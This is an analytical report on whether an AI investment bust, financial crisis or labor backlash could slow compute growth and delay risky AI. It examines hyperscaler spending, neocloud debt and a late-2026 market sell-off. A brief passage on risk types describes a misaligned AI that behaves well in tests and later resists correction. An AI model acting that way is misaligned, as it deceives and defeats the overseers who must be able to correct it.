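# Economic Shocks and Labor Backlash as Brakes on AI Scaling

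## The compute buildout and the argument that an economic shock could slow it

AI companies have made their systems more capable largely by using more computing power each year. This growth, often called scaling, depends on capital, electricity, building permits and political tolerance. A stock-market crash, a financial crisis or a wave of job losses could threaten any of these. Some people who fear that advanced AI could be catastrophic have therefore asked whether such a shock would slow its development, and whether the delay would make the world safer.

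### Compute and AI progress

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train, test and run AI models. One can measure it in arithmetic operations, in money spent on chips and data centers, or in chips of a standard type. The research organization Epoch AI uses a standard chip, converting every chip into an equivalent number of H100s, an AI processor made by Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly 17 times as many as two years earlier. About half of OpenAI's compute that year went to research and development (R&D), which covers experiments and the training of new models, and the other half went to inference, or running finished models for customers. Only the R&D half improves the next model, though inference earns revenue that helps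 pay for R&D.

More compute lets a developer train a larger model on more data, which Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports has consistently improved performance. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, as developers ran more chips in parallel, trained for longer and bought better chips. Their training costs rose about 3.5-fold a year.

Compute also contributes to progress in a less visible way, because researchers need chips to run the experiments that lead to better training methods. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model both effects in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They assume that compute, not the supply of researchers, limits the search for better methods. In their model, halving the growth of R&D compute also halves the growth of the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working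 time, that an AI model completes at a stated success rate.

### Who pays for it

OpenAI and Anthropic, the best-known developers, own very little of the hardware they use and rent compute from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. As of March 2026 neither had a public credit rating, and Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, doubts that they could support borrowing on this scale by themselves. When they sign with a large cloud company, they in effect rely on its creditworthiness as well as its chips.

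Those large cloud companies, or hyperscalers, are Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle. They own most AI data centers. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts the combined 2026 capital spending plans of the first four and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, at as much as $828 billion. Capital spending is money spent on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment. The total is only a rough measure of AI investment because it leaves out Oracle and covers everything these companies build.

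PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) reports that the five hyperscalers together spent $31.8 billion more on property and equipment in their latest quarter than their operations generated. Only Microsoft covered its spending from its operations. The other four drew on reserves or raised money, so how much they can build now depends more on investor sentiment, though they are not necessarily in trouble. In late October 2026, worry about the spending helped wipe more than $1 trillion off the value of large technology companies in a day.

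Most of the money goes to makers of chips and other equipment. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a campus drawing 200 megawatts, about as much electricity as 150,000 to 200,000 American homes use, costs roughly $8.2 billion. That includes $2.2 billion for the building, $0.4 billion for power connections, and $5.6 billion for computing equipment, chiefly servers full of AI chips. Nvidia benefits the most. Its data-center revenue was $107.6 billion in one quarter, with about $60 billion of that coming from hyperscalers, according to *Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta* (2026) by Aktiencheck, a German stock-market site.

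Neoclouds are younger companies that borrow to buy AI chips and rent them out. CoreWeave (2026), whose customers include OpenAI, reported operating income of $207 million and interest costs of $846 million for the third quarter of 2026. Its debt is near $47 billion, according to Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026). Its chief executive expects customer prepayments and hardware partners such as Nvidia to fund most of next year's spending, which means Nvidia would be helping one of its own chip customers pay.

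Lenders help finance all of these companies. Hyperscalers sold more than $100 billion of bonds in 2025, according to *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own. They also borrow indirectly. A hyperscaler and its partners set up a separate company that raises debt, builds the data center and leases it to the hyperscaler. Private credit funds (which lend outside the banking system and the public bond market) and other institutions hold the debt, while banks provide the separate company with funding lines. Most of the debt stays off the hyperscaler's balance sheet.

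Meta's Hyperion project in the United States is funded mostly with outside capital. Meta sold 80 percent of the project to Blue Owl, a private credit firm, and their joint company then borrowed $27 billion of the roughly $30 billion cost. Meta will rent the site in four-year terms from 2029. If it leaves early and the site sells for less than a guaranteed minimum, Meta must make up the difference. Van Nieuwerburgh cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that outside capital will fund more than half of the roughly $2.9 trillion hyperscalers will need for additional compute from 2025 to 2028.

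### Three meanings of a slowdown

People use "slowdown" for at least three different things: a lower level of compute, a lower growth rate, and a complete stop. Suppose a developer doubles its compute every year. A crash might pause building for a year, after which the yearly doubling resumes. It might instead stretch each doubling to two years, which halves the growth rate on a logarithmic scale. Or the developer might stop adding compute permanently.

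| Year | No shock | Lower level, same growth | Half the growth rate | Complete stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 200 | 100 | 141 | 100 |
| 2 | 400 | 200 | 200 | 100 |
| 3 | 800 | 400 | 283 | 100 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 800 | 400 | 100 |

At half the growth rate, compute still quadruples in four years, but the developer reaches any given amount later. If it instead loses one year of building, it reaches 1,600 units in year five instead of year four and stays one year behind. At half the growth rate, it reaches 1,600 units in year eight, four years late, and the delay keeps growing. Even if building stops completely, 100 units keep running, and researchers can still train new models on them.

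A company's stock of compute can keep growing for quite some time after it cuts capital spending, because each year's purchases add to what it already has. If a company starts with 100 units of compute and buys 100 more every year, it has 200 after one year, then 300, then 400. Its annual growth rate falls from 100 percent to 50 and then 33, even though its spending is flat. Chips also improve. Epoch AI finds that a dollar has bought about 49 percent more AI computing performance each year since 2023.

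Growth in AI computing power has already slowed without a crash. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The market-research firm TrendForce, as reported in Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*, expects capital spending by nine American and Chinese cloud companies to rise 106 percent in 2026, to $957 billion, and 60 percent in 2027. On those figures, the growth rate would fall sharply in 2027, but spending would rise by more dollars (at least $540 billion) than in 2026 (about $490 billion).

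The effect of a shock also depends on whose compute is measured. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. For a few years, they could keep growing in a weak market by taking capacity from other users. Once they use most of the world's capacity, quadrupling their compute each year would require global AI capital spending to more than double annually, starting from perhaps $1 trillion. Epoch AI doubts that this is possible unless AI speeds up the whole economy. Frontier compute growth may therefore slow before 2030 even without a shock, and only the additional delay should be attributed to a shock.

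### The harms and the risks

The shocks at issue are a collapse of AI investment, a financial crisis, and rapid job loss. These are nonlethal harms, meaning they kill nobody directly, though a deep recession can wreck many lives and may shorten some. A disaster in which AI kills people would give governments a much plainer reason to restrict AI.

A delay might prevent far worse catastrophes, either mass death or a lasting loss of human control over the future. These could come from four sources.

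An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals its developers did not intend. A capable misaligned system might behave well in tests and later resist correction. At worst, people could be unable to regain control of it.

Misuse means deliberately using AI to cause harm, for example to design a pathogen or attack a power grid. The system may work exactly as its developers built it.

Accident risk is the risk of harm from AI failures or careless operation, without hostile intent. For instance, an operator might give an unreliable system control of critical equipment because a competitor has done so without apparent consequences.

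Structural risk comes from how AI changes competition, power and institutions. Rival states might skip safety tests for fear of falling behind, or a small group might use AI to take lasting control of an economy or an army. The outcome could be terrible even if every AI system worked as designed.

A delay could move these four in different directions. Two more years might help researchers detect misaligned systems, but might also help a less careful state catch up with the leaders.

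### Five premises

The case for an economic brake on catastrophic risk comes down to five premises.

1. A severe economic shock occurs, or a severe labor backlash: organized or electoral opposition to AI that springs from actual or feared job loss.
2. It lowers the growth of compute, either through finance, when investors and lenders hold back money, or through rules, such as moratoria on data centers (legal pauses on permits or construction for a stated period).
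3. Lower compute growth delays dangerous capabilities.
4. People use the added time to reduce risk.
5. No other risk grows by as much as the delay takes away.

If all five hold, the shock leaves catastrophic risk lower than it would otherwise have been. If any one fails, the conclusion no longer follows. Without a shock, the argument is only hypothetical. A crash could halve share prices while the hyperscalers keep building from cash and reserves, so that compute grows as before. If developers make up for scarce chips with better algorithms, dangerous systems may arrive just as soon. The delay could be wasted, for example because the same crash cut funding for safety researchers. Even a well-used delay could do more harm than good if it gave the lead to a more reckless developer.

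A shock might still lower risk in other ways, such as by making companies more cautious about what they release, but that would be a separate argument.

The argument can be unlikely to hold even if each of its five premises is likely. For illustration, if every premise had an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, all five would be true about 33 percent of the time; at 60 percent each, the figure is about 8 percent. The argument is somewhat more likely to hold because either finance or rules would be enough to slow compute growth. Someone could still accept every premise and think a depression would do more harm than good.

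### Early forms of the idea

Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) is mainly about deliberate restraint. Grace complained that people who feared extinction from AI had dismissed slowing it down with hardly any thought, while they took on technical problems that looked just as hard. She defined slowing down broadly, to include shifting effort from dangerous work to safer work, halting some kinds of system until developers could be confident they were safe, and losing speed in general. Her example of a general loss of speed was a decline in AI funding, which an investment bust would cause.

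Grace pointed out that societies often hold back valuable technologies, such as nuclear energy and human cloning, over safety or ethics. She thought even ignorant regulation would slow AI, since slowing a broad field takes much less understanding than speeding one up. She used a simple game to answer the worry that a more reckless rival would win the race. In the game, building powerful AI carries a 50 percent chance of destroying everything. Each player does best to build if the other builds and hold off if the other holds off, so racing is not always the right choice.

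She noted that a one-year delay gives the world eight billion more person-years, of which only a tiny part has to go to something useful. Diplomacy and public opinion can also change a great deal in a year. She was unsure whether near-term efforts to slow AI were a good idea, but tentatively guessed that they were.

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller made the backlash version of this argument in a May 2023 essay. He argued that forecasts of when AI would match human abilities mostly assumed that talent and money would keep flowing into the field. He expected the public to come to see AI as evil and to treat its developers accordingly. His first trigger for the backlash was job loss, and the others included sexual and violent uses of AI. He thought lawyers, accountants, journalists and software engineers might lose their jobs before manual workers did. These professionals are educated and politically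 engaged, and they would have time to organize once unemployed. He guessed that the backlash would take 5 to 20 years to develop.

In Miller's account, moral stigma would slow AI development. Researchers would leave a field that made them outcasts, investors would avoid it as many already avoid tobacco or weapons, and suppliers of chips, cloud services and legal advice would refuse to serve AI companies. Laws would be easier to pass once most people condemned the work, and citizens would help enforce them by reporting violators. He claimed that such a peaceful movement could slow AI more than a formal moratorium would, and that it would make human-level AI much less likely by 2043. He took no position in the essay on whether the backlash would be good.

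## When falling share prices reduce spending on compute

A stock-market crash slows the growth of compute only if it changes what companies spend. When a company's share price falls, its shareholders are poorer, but the company has as much cash as before and can still pay for the chips it has ordered. It will buy less compute only if it cannot raise the money it needs, or if its managers decide that more chips would not earn back their cost.

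### How a price fall reaches a company's budget

A company can buy chips with cash from its business, with money from selling new shares, or with borrowed money.

Operating cash flow is roughly what customers pay minus running costs. A fall in share prices barely affects it at first. Advertisers, for example, keep paying Google when Alphabet's shares fall. But some cloud customers are AI developers that pay with investors' money. Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI was $10 billion in the September quarter, about 11 percent of Microsoft's total, according to Aktiencheck's *Hyperscaler-Aktien im Nachthandel* (2026). OpenAI's own revenue that quarter was also about $10 billion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports*, so it must have met many of its other costs with money it had raised. If investors gave OpenAI less, Microsoft would eventually earn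 less.

The hyperscalers could pay for a lot of compute without outside money. The five of them and CoreWeave, which the credit-rating agency Moody's tracks together, generated $644 billion of cash after dividends in the year to June 2026, and Moody's expects them to put more than $800 billion into capital spending in 2026, according to Key4biz's *Investimenti AI a oltre 1.000 miliardi di dollari nel 2027*. Cash flow therefore covers about 80 percent of the spending, so without outside money the six would have to cut it by about a fifth. They would still be spending more than nine large American and Chinese cloud companies did in 2025 (about $465 billion, working back from TrendForce's figures). The real cut might be deeper, since they also have debts to repay. By mid-2026 the hyperscalers had also committed to another $2.8 trillion in future payments that Moody's mostly leaves out of their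 debt, including about $1 trillion in data center leases that had not yet begun. Some of those commitments are for compute, which makes compute spending harder to cut.

When a company's share price falls, selling new shares becomes a more expensive way to raise money. To raise $10 billion, a company must sell 100 million shares at $100 each but 200 million at $50, which leaves its existing owners with a smaller stake for the same chips. This may matter even to a hyperscaler, since Alphabet announced an $85 billion share sale in mid-2026, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Moodys says unprecedented AI spending threatens credit quality* (2026). Young companies that want to list for the first time are more exposed. The Business Times' *Market sell-off, rising rates test AI data centre deal boom* reports that three data-center companies, AirTrunk, Firmus and SB Energy, had their listings pulled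 or paused within about a week in October. Firmus had hoped to raise $5 billion while carrying about $30 billion of debt.

Lenders care about share prices because shareholders take the first losses. A business worth $100 billion that owes $20 billion can lose 80 percent of its value before its lenders lose money, but only 20 percent if it owes $80 billion. So when a heavily indebted company's share price falls, its lenders ask for more interest or stop lending. If the company's old bonds fall in price, their yield (the return to someone who buys them now) rises, but the company keeps paying the interest it first agreed to. It pays the higher rate only when it borrows again or replaces an old loan. Moody's warns that many private loans fall due between 2027 and 2029, according to Reuters' *AI financing driving private credit growth as refinancing risks rise, Moody's says*.

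A debt sale that falls short does not always stop construction. QTS, a data-center operator owned by the investment firm Blackstone, sought $800 million in a private debt sale in October but raised about $300 million, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Freedom Bunker's *First Junk, Now Investment Grade* (2026). QTS has an investment-grade rating, meaning that rating agencies think it is fairly unlikely to default. It had wanted the money to replace an existing bank loan, so the old loan stayed in place.

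### Why neoclouds suffer first

Neoclouds have no advertising or software business to pay for their chips. CoreWeave's interest costs were already about four times its operating income in the third quarter. The research firm CreditSights expects the company to burn through around $80 billion of cash over three and a half years, according to Mint's *The riskiest corner of the AI trade is crashing into higher rates*. Interest on $10 billion of new debt would cost $750 million a year at 7.5 percent, but $1.8 billion at 18 percent, which is close to the yield on some CoreWeave bonds in late November.

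Credit default swaps, which insure a company's debt, show how lenders rank these companies by risk. The buyer pays a yearly fee, and the seller covers the loss if the company defaults. In early November it cost about $11 a year to insure $100 of CoreWeave's debt, about $3 for Oracle's and $1.40 for Nvidia's, according to UA.News' *CoreWeave bond yield exceeds 16%*. KSL's *Why are credit default swaps unnerving AI investors?*, a Reuters explainer, equates a fee of about $11 with a 63 percent chance that CoreWeave defaults within five years. That probably overstates the danger, because sellers also charge for bearing the risk. A single small trade can also move the price a lot, because there are sometimes fewer than ten trades a day even for large companies.

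CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, said in November that the company would not issue unsecured debt (debt with no particular assets behind it) at current yields. It was preparing a $4 billion loan at 7 to 7.5 percent instead, according to Asianet Newsable's *CoreWeave’s Bonds Signal Cooling Investor Angst On Elevated Debt Load*. Several of its earlier loans are secured by chips and long-term customer contracts. Those lenders worry less about the chips' resale value, but they need a few large customers, mainly Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta, to keep paying.

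If a neocloud stops ordering chips while they are scarce, the world's total compute may not fall, because a richer company can buy them instead.

### The sell-off of October to December 2026

The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, reached a record on October 6, but by the middle of the month investors were worrying about data-center debt. On October 15, Westbrook reported in *Cost of AI default insurance spikes as data centre confidence wobbles* that insurance against default by Oracle, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia had reached record prices. CoreWeave's shares were down 28 percent for the week at one point that day, and recovered somewhat after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spoke up for the company.

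The alarm over spending was broader at the end of October. The technology-heavy Nasdaq composite fell 2.9 percent on October 30, after four hyperscalers and SpaceX had published their results, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Part of the drop had little to do with data-center budgets, because the chipmaker Intel had just issued a poor forecast.

A much larger drop came on November 5, two days after midterm elections in which Democrats won and voters in several places backed limits on data centers. The S&P 500 fell 4.4 percent and the Nasdaq 5.5 percent. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the chipmaker AMD fell 17.3 percent, CoreWeave 9.8 percent and Nvidia 9.3 percent, while Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Alphabet lost between 2 and 4 percent. This is roughly what one would expect if investors thought fewer data centers would be built, because chipmakers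 would lose sales while the hyperscalers would at least save cash.

Nvidia's chief executive, Huang, then resigned on November 12, after a relationship with a Chinese technology executive raised national-security concerns. The company's market value fell by just under $600 billion that week, while the S&P 500 gained 2.5 percent, according to WHDH's *Stocks fall but Wall Street notches a winning week*.

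In the following week, the worst of the autumn, the Nasdaq had its largest weekly loss since March 2020, according to The Straits Times' *Wall St ends sharply lower on AI selloff*. Nvidia's shares fell 23 percent over the week, even though it reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, more than double the figure of a year earlier. Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time, at $83 each. They closed 17 percent higher on their first day, November 19, then fell 8.5 percent the next day as the whole market dropped. Anthropic had raised $81 billion by the Wall Street Journal's count, or $91 billion by that of Agence France-Presse as carried by Daily Sabah, so a popular company could still raise money in a falling market.

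The Nasdaq fell 10.0 percent that week. It closed at 25,136 on November 13 and at 22,618 on November 20, according to La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 11/20/2026* (2026). Fakti.bg, a Bulgarian news site, gives the week's loss as 5.3 percent, but that was Friday's loss alone. Most other outlets give 10 percent.

Prices swung sharply in the last week of November. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on Monday and shares rallied. By Wednesday, November 25, Anthropic was trading below $83 and the yield on CoreWeave's 2031 bonds had reached almost 18 percent. Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout* reported record prices for insurance against default by Oracle, Alphabet, SpaceX and CoreWeave. Yet the Nasdaq ended that week 6.7 percent higher, according to La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 11/27/2026* (2026). That left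 it about 13 percent below its October record, compared with about 18 percent a week earlier.

On December 3 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's revenue was well short of its internal target. In overnight trading CoreWeave's shares fell about 7 percent and Oracle's almost 5 percent, while Microsoft's fell less than 2 percent. By then Anthropic's shares had risen to 45 percent above their listing price.

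### OpenAI's revenue

The Journal's report, which also ran as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $50 billion at the end of November. Companies often calculate annualized revenue by multiplying one month's revenue by twelve, but OpenAI combines active subscriptions with a projection from recent usage. OpenAI's figure had barely changed in two months and was nearly 20 percent below the company's internal outlook, which implies a target of about $62 billion. The Journal's sources blamed the lukewarm reception of GPT-6.2, OpenAI's latest model. Reuters could not immediately verify the report.

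In late September, however, a source had told Reuters that OpenAI's annualized revenue was approaching $70 billion, up more than 70 percent since the start of July, according to CNA's *OpenAI's annualized recurring revenue nears $70 billion, source says*. OpenAI almost certainly did not lose more than a quarter of its sales in two months, as the two reports would imply if both were accurate. By October 9, Reuters had a lower figure for September, almost $50 billion.

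News reports explain the $20 billion gap between OpenAI's revenue and an earlier estimate in two ways. In Reuters' *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026), a source attributes most of the gap to an attempt to compare OpenAI directly with Anthropic, which counts sales that cloud companies such as Amazon make on its behalf. OpenAI leaves those sales out. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* also mentions the comparison, but says investors reached the higher estimate by adding 70 percent growth to an August figure of $40 billion, which gives $68 billion.

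OpenAI's reported third-quarter revenue of about $10 billion roughly fits annualized revenue of $50 billion at the end of the quarter, by OpenAI's own way of counting. If annualized revenue rose steadily by 70 percent over the quarter to reach $50 billion, it began at about $29 billion, and revenue for the three months would be about $10 billion. If it ended at $70 billion, the quarter should have brought in about $14 billion. It remains unclear whether $70 billion was a fair estimate of sales under Anthropic's definition or a mistake. OpenAI's accounts should settle this if it goes public.

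The stall matters because OpenAI has agreed to buy about $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade. That would be almost $190 billion a year if spread evenly over four years, nearly four times its current revenue. OpenAI said it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, so it can pay for a while. But it has already cut the size of its latest funding round and lowered the valuation it was seeking.

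### Interest rates, scandal and doubts about AI

Interest rates would have hurt technology shares this autumn even if nobody had doubted AI. The yield on ten-year US government debt was 5.16 percent on November 13, and producer prices had risen 6.5 percent in a year, according to RTTNews' *Nasdaq, S&P 500 Close In The Red But Dow Posts Modest Gain* (2026). Investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise its rate in December. Higher rates reduce the value of companies most when their profits lie far in the future. If investors want a 10 percent annual return instead of 9 percent, a profit due in ten years loses about 9 percent of its present value, compared with about 1 percent for a profit due next year.

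Rising rates cannot explain the share losses on November 5, because the ten-year yield fell that day from 4.90 to 4.84 percent. Huang's resignation cannot explain them either, because it came later. Worries about AI spending and the votes on data centers are the most plausible main cause. In the week Huang resigned, the losses were mostly confined to Nvidia.

The fall in share prices during the week of Anthropic's listing is much harder to explain. The Dow Jones index, which gives more weight to traditional industries, fell 8 percent, almost as much as the S&P 500. trend's *US-Börsen tiefrot* reports that selling spread to emerging markets, risky corporate bonds and precious metals. Nvidia also faced a report that US regulators were examining its accounting. Interest rates, the accounting report and doubts about AI all weighed on prices at once, and I would not trust any estimate of how much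 each contributed.

The effect on compute spending depends on why share prices fall. A scandal at Nvidia does not make a data center less profitable for its owner. High interest rates make every building project more expensive, whatever investors think of AI. Doubts about AI revenue are probably the most likely to reduce chip orders, because they concern whether the chips will earn back their cost.

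### What companies still planned to spend

Despite the sell-off, the main forecasters expect capital spending to rise in 2027. Moody's expects the six companies it covers to pass $1 trillion. TrendForce expects the nine it covers to pass $1.5 trillion, a forecast also reported in EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026). Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Moody's* (2026) reports that JPMorgan, which counts all AI-related capital spending, expects it to almost double to $1.4 trillion in 2027 and then level off.

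| Forecaster | Whose spending | 2026 | 2027 | Implied growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moody's | Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta, Oracle, CoreWeave | over $800 billion | over $1 trillion | about 25% |
| TrendForce | The same five hyperscalers, ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu | $957 billion | over $1.5 trillion | about 60% |
| JPMorgan | All AI-related capital spending | over $700 billion (implied) | $1.4 trillion | nearly 100% |

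The two forecasts cover different groups of companies, but that does not fully explain the gap between 25 and 60 percent growth. TrendForce's total is about $160 billion above Moody's in 2026 and about $530 billion above it in 2027. For the four Chinese companies to account for the whole difference, their spending would have to more than triple in a year. So either the forecasters also disagree about the American companies, or Moody's "over $1 trillion" means well over $1 trillion.

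TrendForce published its forecast on October 14, before the worst of the sell-off, and had just raised its growth forecast for 2027 from 50 percent. Moody's had forecast spending of about $1 trillion for 2027 in July and nearly $1 trillion in October, and it had not lowered its forecast by November 30, after two months of falling share prices. It did expect shortages of chips and power to make American data centers slower and more expensive to build. Some longer-range estimates came down, however. *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (Thoelcke, 2026) reports that Stephanie Link of the investment firm Hightower said on November 11 that data-center spending up to 2030 might be $3 trillion to $4 trillion, not the $7 trillion projected before.

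These dollar figures probably overstate the growth of compute. TrendForce expects revenue from AI servers to rise by about 92 percent in 2027, to nearly $920 billion, but server shipments to rise by only 36 percent. The average server would then cost about 41 percent more. Part of that increase pays for the extra computing power that newer systems fit into each rack. The rest comes from higher prices for the same parts, especially memory, which is in short supply. Some suppliers also want payment in advance, which counts as spending before any equipment arrives.

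Suppose spending on AI hardware rises 60 percent. If a dollar buys 49 percent more compute than the year before, as Epoch AI found for recent years, companies add about 138 percent more new compute than they did the previous year. If expensive memory cancels out that improvement, they add only 60 percent more. If a dollar buys 20 percent less compute than the year before, they add 28 percent more. Rising prices can therefore slow the growth of compute even when capital spending is at a record high.

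### Would a crash cut orders?

Benjamin Todd, a founder of the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, wrote an essay on what a crash in AI stocks might mean. A reader argued in the comments that AI progress depends on exponential growth in money and staff, so a bust would slow AI much more than the dot-com bust slowed the technology of its day. Todd agreed that a large and lasting fall in investment would slow AI a lot. But he thought stocks could crash without investment falling much, because the hyperscalers' revenues do not depend heavily on the economic cycle. Past investment has also already determined much of the coming growth in compute. If companies cut spending now, compute growth might not slow for a couple of years, and by then new advances might have brought investors back. The reader found this persuasive and came to think a self-reinforcing decline less likely.

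Todd also said his argument seemed stronger when he first wrote the essay. Since then, companies have borrowed to pay for more of the compute, and the hyperscalers now spend a much larger share of their revenue on it.

The latest reports from companies that rent out chips support his view. CoreWeave said it was largely sold out through 2027, and rents for its older chips rose 30 to 50 percent in a quarter, according to Thoelcke. Oracle had 97.9 percent of its AI chips in use and was charging 20 percent more when customers renewed contracts. These figures come from the sellers, and some of the demand comes from AI developers, who may not be able to pay if their investors stop funding them.

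Strong companies could also still borrow. Goldman Sachs counted $67 billion of AI-related bond sales in the week or so after October 29, which included the November 5 drop. JPMorgan expects companies to raise $450 billion for AI from investment-grade bonds in 2027, up from $368 billion in 2026.

On the opposing view, a fall in share prices causes further falls. Financing becomes more expensive, so companies postpone data centers. Chipmakers and power-equipment suppliers then lose orders, their own shares fall, and there is less money for further construction. Nvidia has also invested in its customers and backed some of their data-center loans, which ties its finances to theirs. *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (Croucher, 2026) reports that Nvidia now says it will be "disciplined and selective" about such support. Oracle is exposed to OpenAI in a similar way. One analyst estimates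 that OpenAI accounts for about half of Oracle's backlog of compute orders. If OpenAI could not pay for those orders, Oracle would still owe the money it borrowed to build, and Moody's rates Oracle's debt only two notches above junk.

I think the disagreement is mainly about how strong this feedback is. Suppose companies cancel $100 billion of orders, and the damage to suppliers and investor confidence leads to another $30 billion of cancellations, then $9 billion, and so on. The total is about $143 billion. If each round is instead 80 percent as large as the one before, the total is $500 billion. If the rounds do not shrink at all, orders keep falling until companies buy only what they can pay for with their own cash.

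That last limit is still high for the hyperscalers, so a crash would be unlikely to stop their building altogether, but it could more easily prevent the growth planned for 2027. To spend $1 trillion with $644 billion of cash flow, Moody's six companies would need more than $350 billion from elsewhere, though their cash flow should grow somewhat by then. Without that money, their spending would fall by about 20 percent instead of rising by the planned 25 percent. S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* forecasts that six large companies, including SpaceX but not CoreWeave, will spend more than their operations generate in both 2026 and 2027, with no recovery until 2029. This shortfall matters more the longer investors stay wary.

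### Figures that would show a turn in investment

The most direct evidence of a fall in compute spending would be the hyperscalers' spending plans for 2027, followed by their actual spending. A cut by one company would not be enough, since another might buy the same chips, and slower growth would not count as a fall. Because prices are changing so much, shipments of AI servers would be a better guide than revenue. A forecast from Nvidia of lower data-center sales for the coming quarter might appear even earlier.

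The price of renting AI chips would help show why orders were falling. If rents kept rising while companies ordered fewer chips, customers would still want compute, and a lack of money, power or parts would be limiting orders. If rents fell along with orders, demand would be weakening, and cheaper loans would do little to revive it.

Data center delays can have causes other than falling share prices. Oracle's Jupiter project in New Mexico, a campus for OpenAI, is running a year late. Reuters' *Oracle, Blue Owl project delay sends ripples through AI financing, sources say* attributes the delay to trouble securing electricity. Lenders became more cautious afterward, which made other projects harder to finance.

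If Oracle's mid-December results show a smaller order backlog or a lower spending plan, that would be early evidence that OpenAI's stalled revenue has begun to reduce construction.

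## Financial crisis, government rescue and the equipment left after a bust

A bust in AI shares can ruin a neocloud without harming most of the economy. In a financial crisis, lenders lose so much that they also stop lending to sound businesses outside AI. This could slow the growth of compute more than a bust confined to AI, because it would also hurt the hyperscalers' other customers. For example, an online shop that cannot renew its bank loan buys fewer ads from Google, which leaves Alphabet with less cash for chips.

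Lenders can multiply a loss because most of what they lend is borrowed. Suppose a lender has made $100 of loans with $90 of borrowed money and $10 of its own, and its own money must equal at least a tenth of its loans. If $5 of AI loans go bad, it has $95 of loans left but only $5 of its own money, enough to support $50 of loans. Unless it can raise new capital, it must cut its loans to other borrowers by $45, nine times what it lost.

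When a bubble bursts, people who bought shares without borrowing lose only their own money. Asia Times (2025) cites a historical survey by the economists Jordà, Schularick and Taylor, who found that asset bubbles threaten financial stability most when credit has grown along with them. Debt played a smaller part in the dot-com boom than in the housing boom, which helps explain why the 2001 recession was fairly mild, according to Planet Money's *What if an AI bubble bursts — and that accelerates AI job losses?* (2026). However, AI companies are now borrowing heavily.

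A recession can also lead a rich company to build less by choice. Google cut its capital spending by about two-thirds in 2009, from $2.4 billion to $0.8 billion, even though its revenue grew about 9 percent that year. In 2010 it spent $4 billion, partly on a large office building in New York.

### How losses could spread

Private credit funds and insurers hold much of the debt of the separate companies that build data centers for hyperscalers. Many of these projects depend on a few giant tenants, as Columbia Business School notes in an article on Van Nieuwerburgh's research, so their loans could go bad together. An insurer that lends to ten data centers has spread its risk little if all ten depend on rent from OpenAI. Moody's expects more owners to refinance by selling bonds backed by pools of loans or leases, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Data centers will need $3 trillion through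 2030, Moody’s says* (2026), which would bring in more kinds of investors.

Van Nieuwerburgh has warned that loan losses could reach $2 trillion if data center borrowing grows as he expects and the boom collapses in about two years, according to Sky News Arabia's *ماذا لو انفجرت فقاعة الذكاء الاصطناعي في أميركا؟*. This excludes losses on shares. In April 2009 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) put losses on American loans and securities at $2.7 trillion, when the US economy was less than half its present size in dollars. Relative to the economy, Van Nieuwerburgh's severe case is about a third as large as the IMF's estimate. But size alone is a poor guide to the harm losses can cause. Subprime mortgages, which set off the 2008 crisis, amounted to only about $1.3 trillion, but they did so much damage because heavily indebted banks held them.

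Hyperscalers' off-balance-sheet commitments have grown eightfold, from $350 billion in 2023 to $2.8 trillion, according to All-Weather Media's *Moody's warns of AI credit risks* (2026). In Moody's breakdown, cited in 杨's *警示AI信用风险，穆迪*, leases on unfinished data centers rose in about a year from $662 billion to over $1 trillion, purchase commitments from $528 billion to $1.57 trillion, and guarantees from $51 billion to $137 billion. Meta alone has disclosed $347 billion of leases that have yet to begin, according to The Business Times' *The huge lurking leverage of AI hyperscalers*.

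These commitments protect lenders as long as the hyperscalers can pay. If Microsoft keeps paying rent on a half-empty data center, its shareholders bear the cost and the building's lenders lose nothing. Lenders lose money if the tenant defaults, or if a short lease ends and nobody else wants the site. Moody's also notes that the companies will not pay every commitment in cash.

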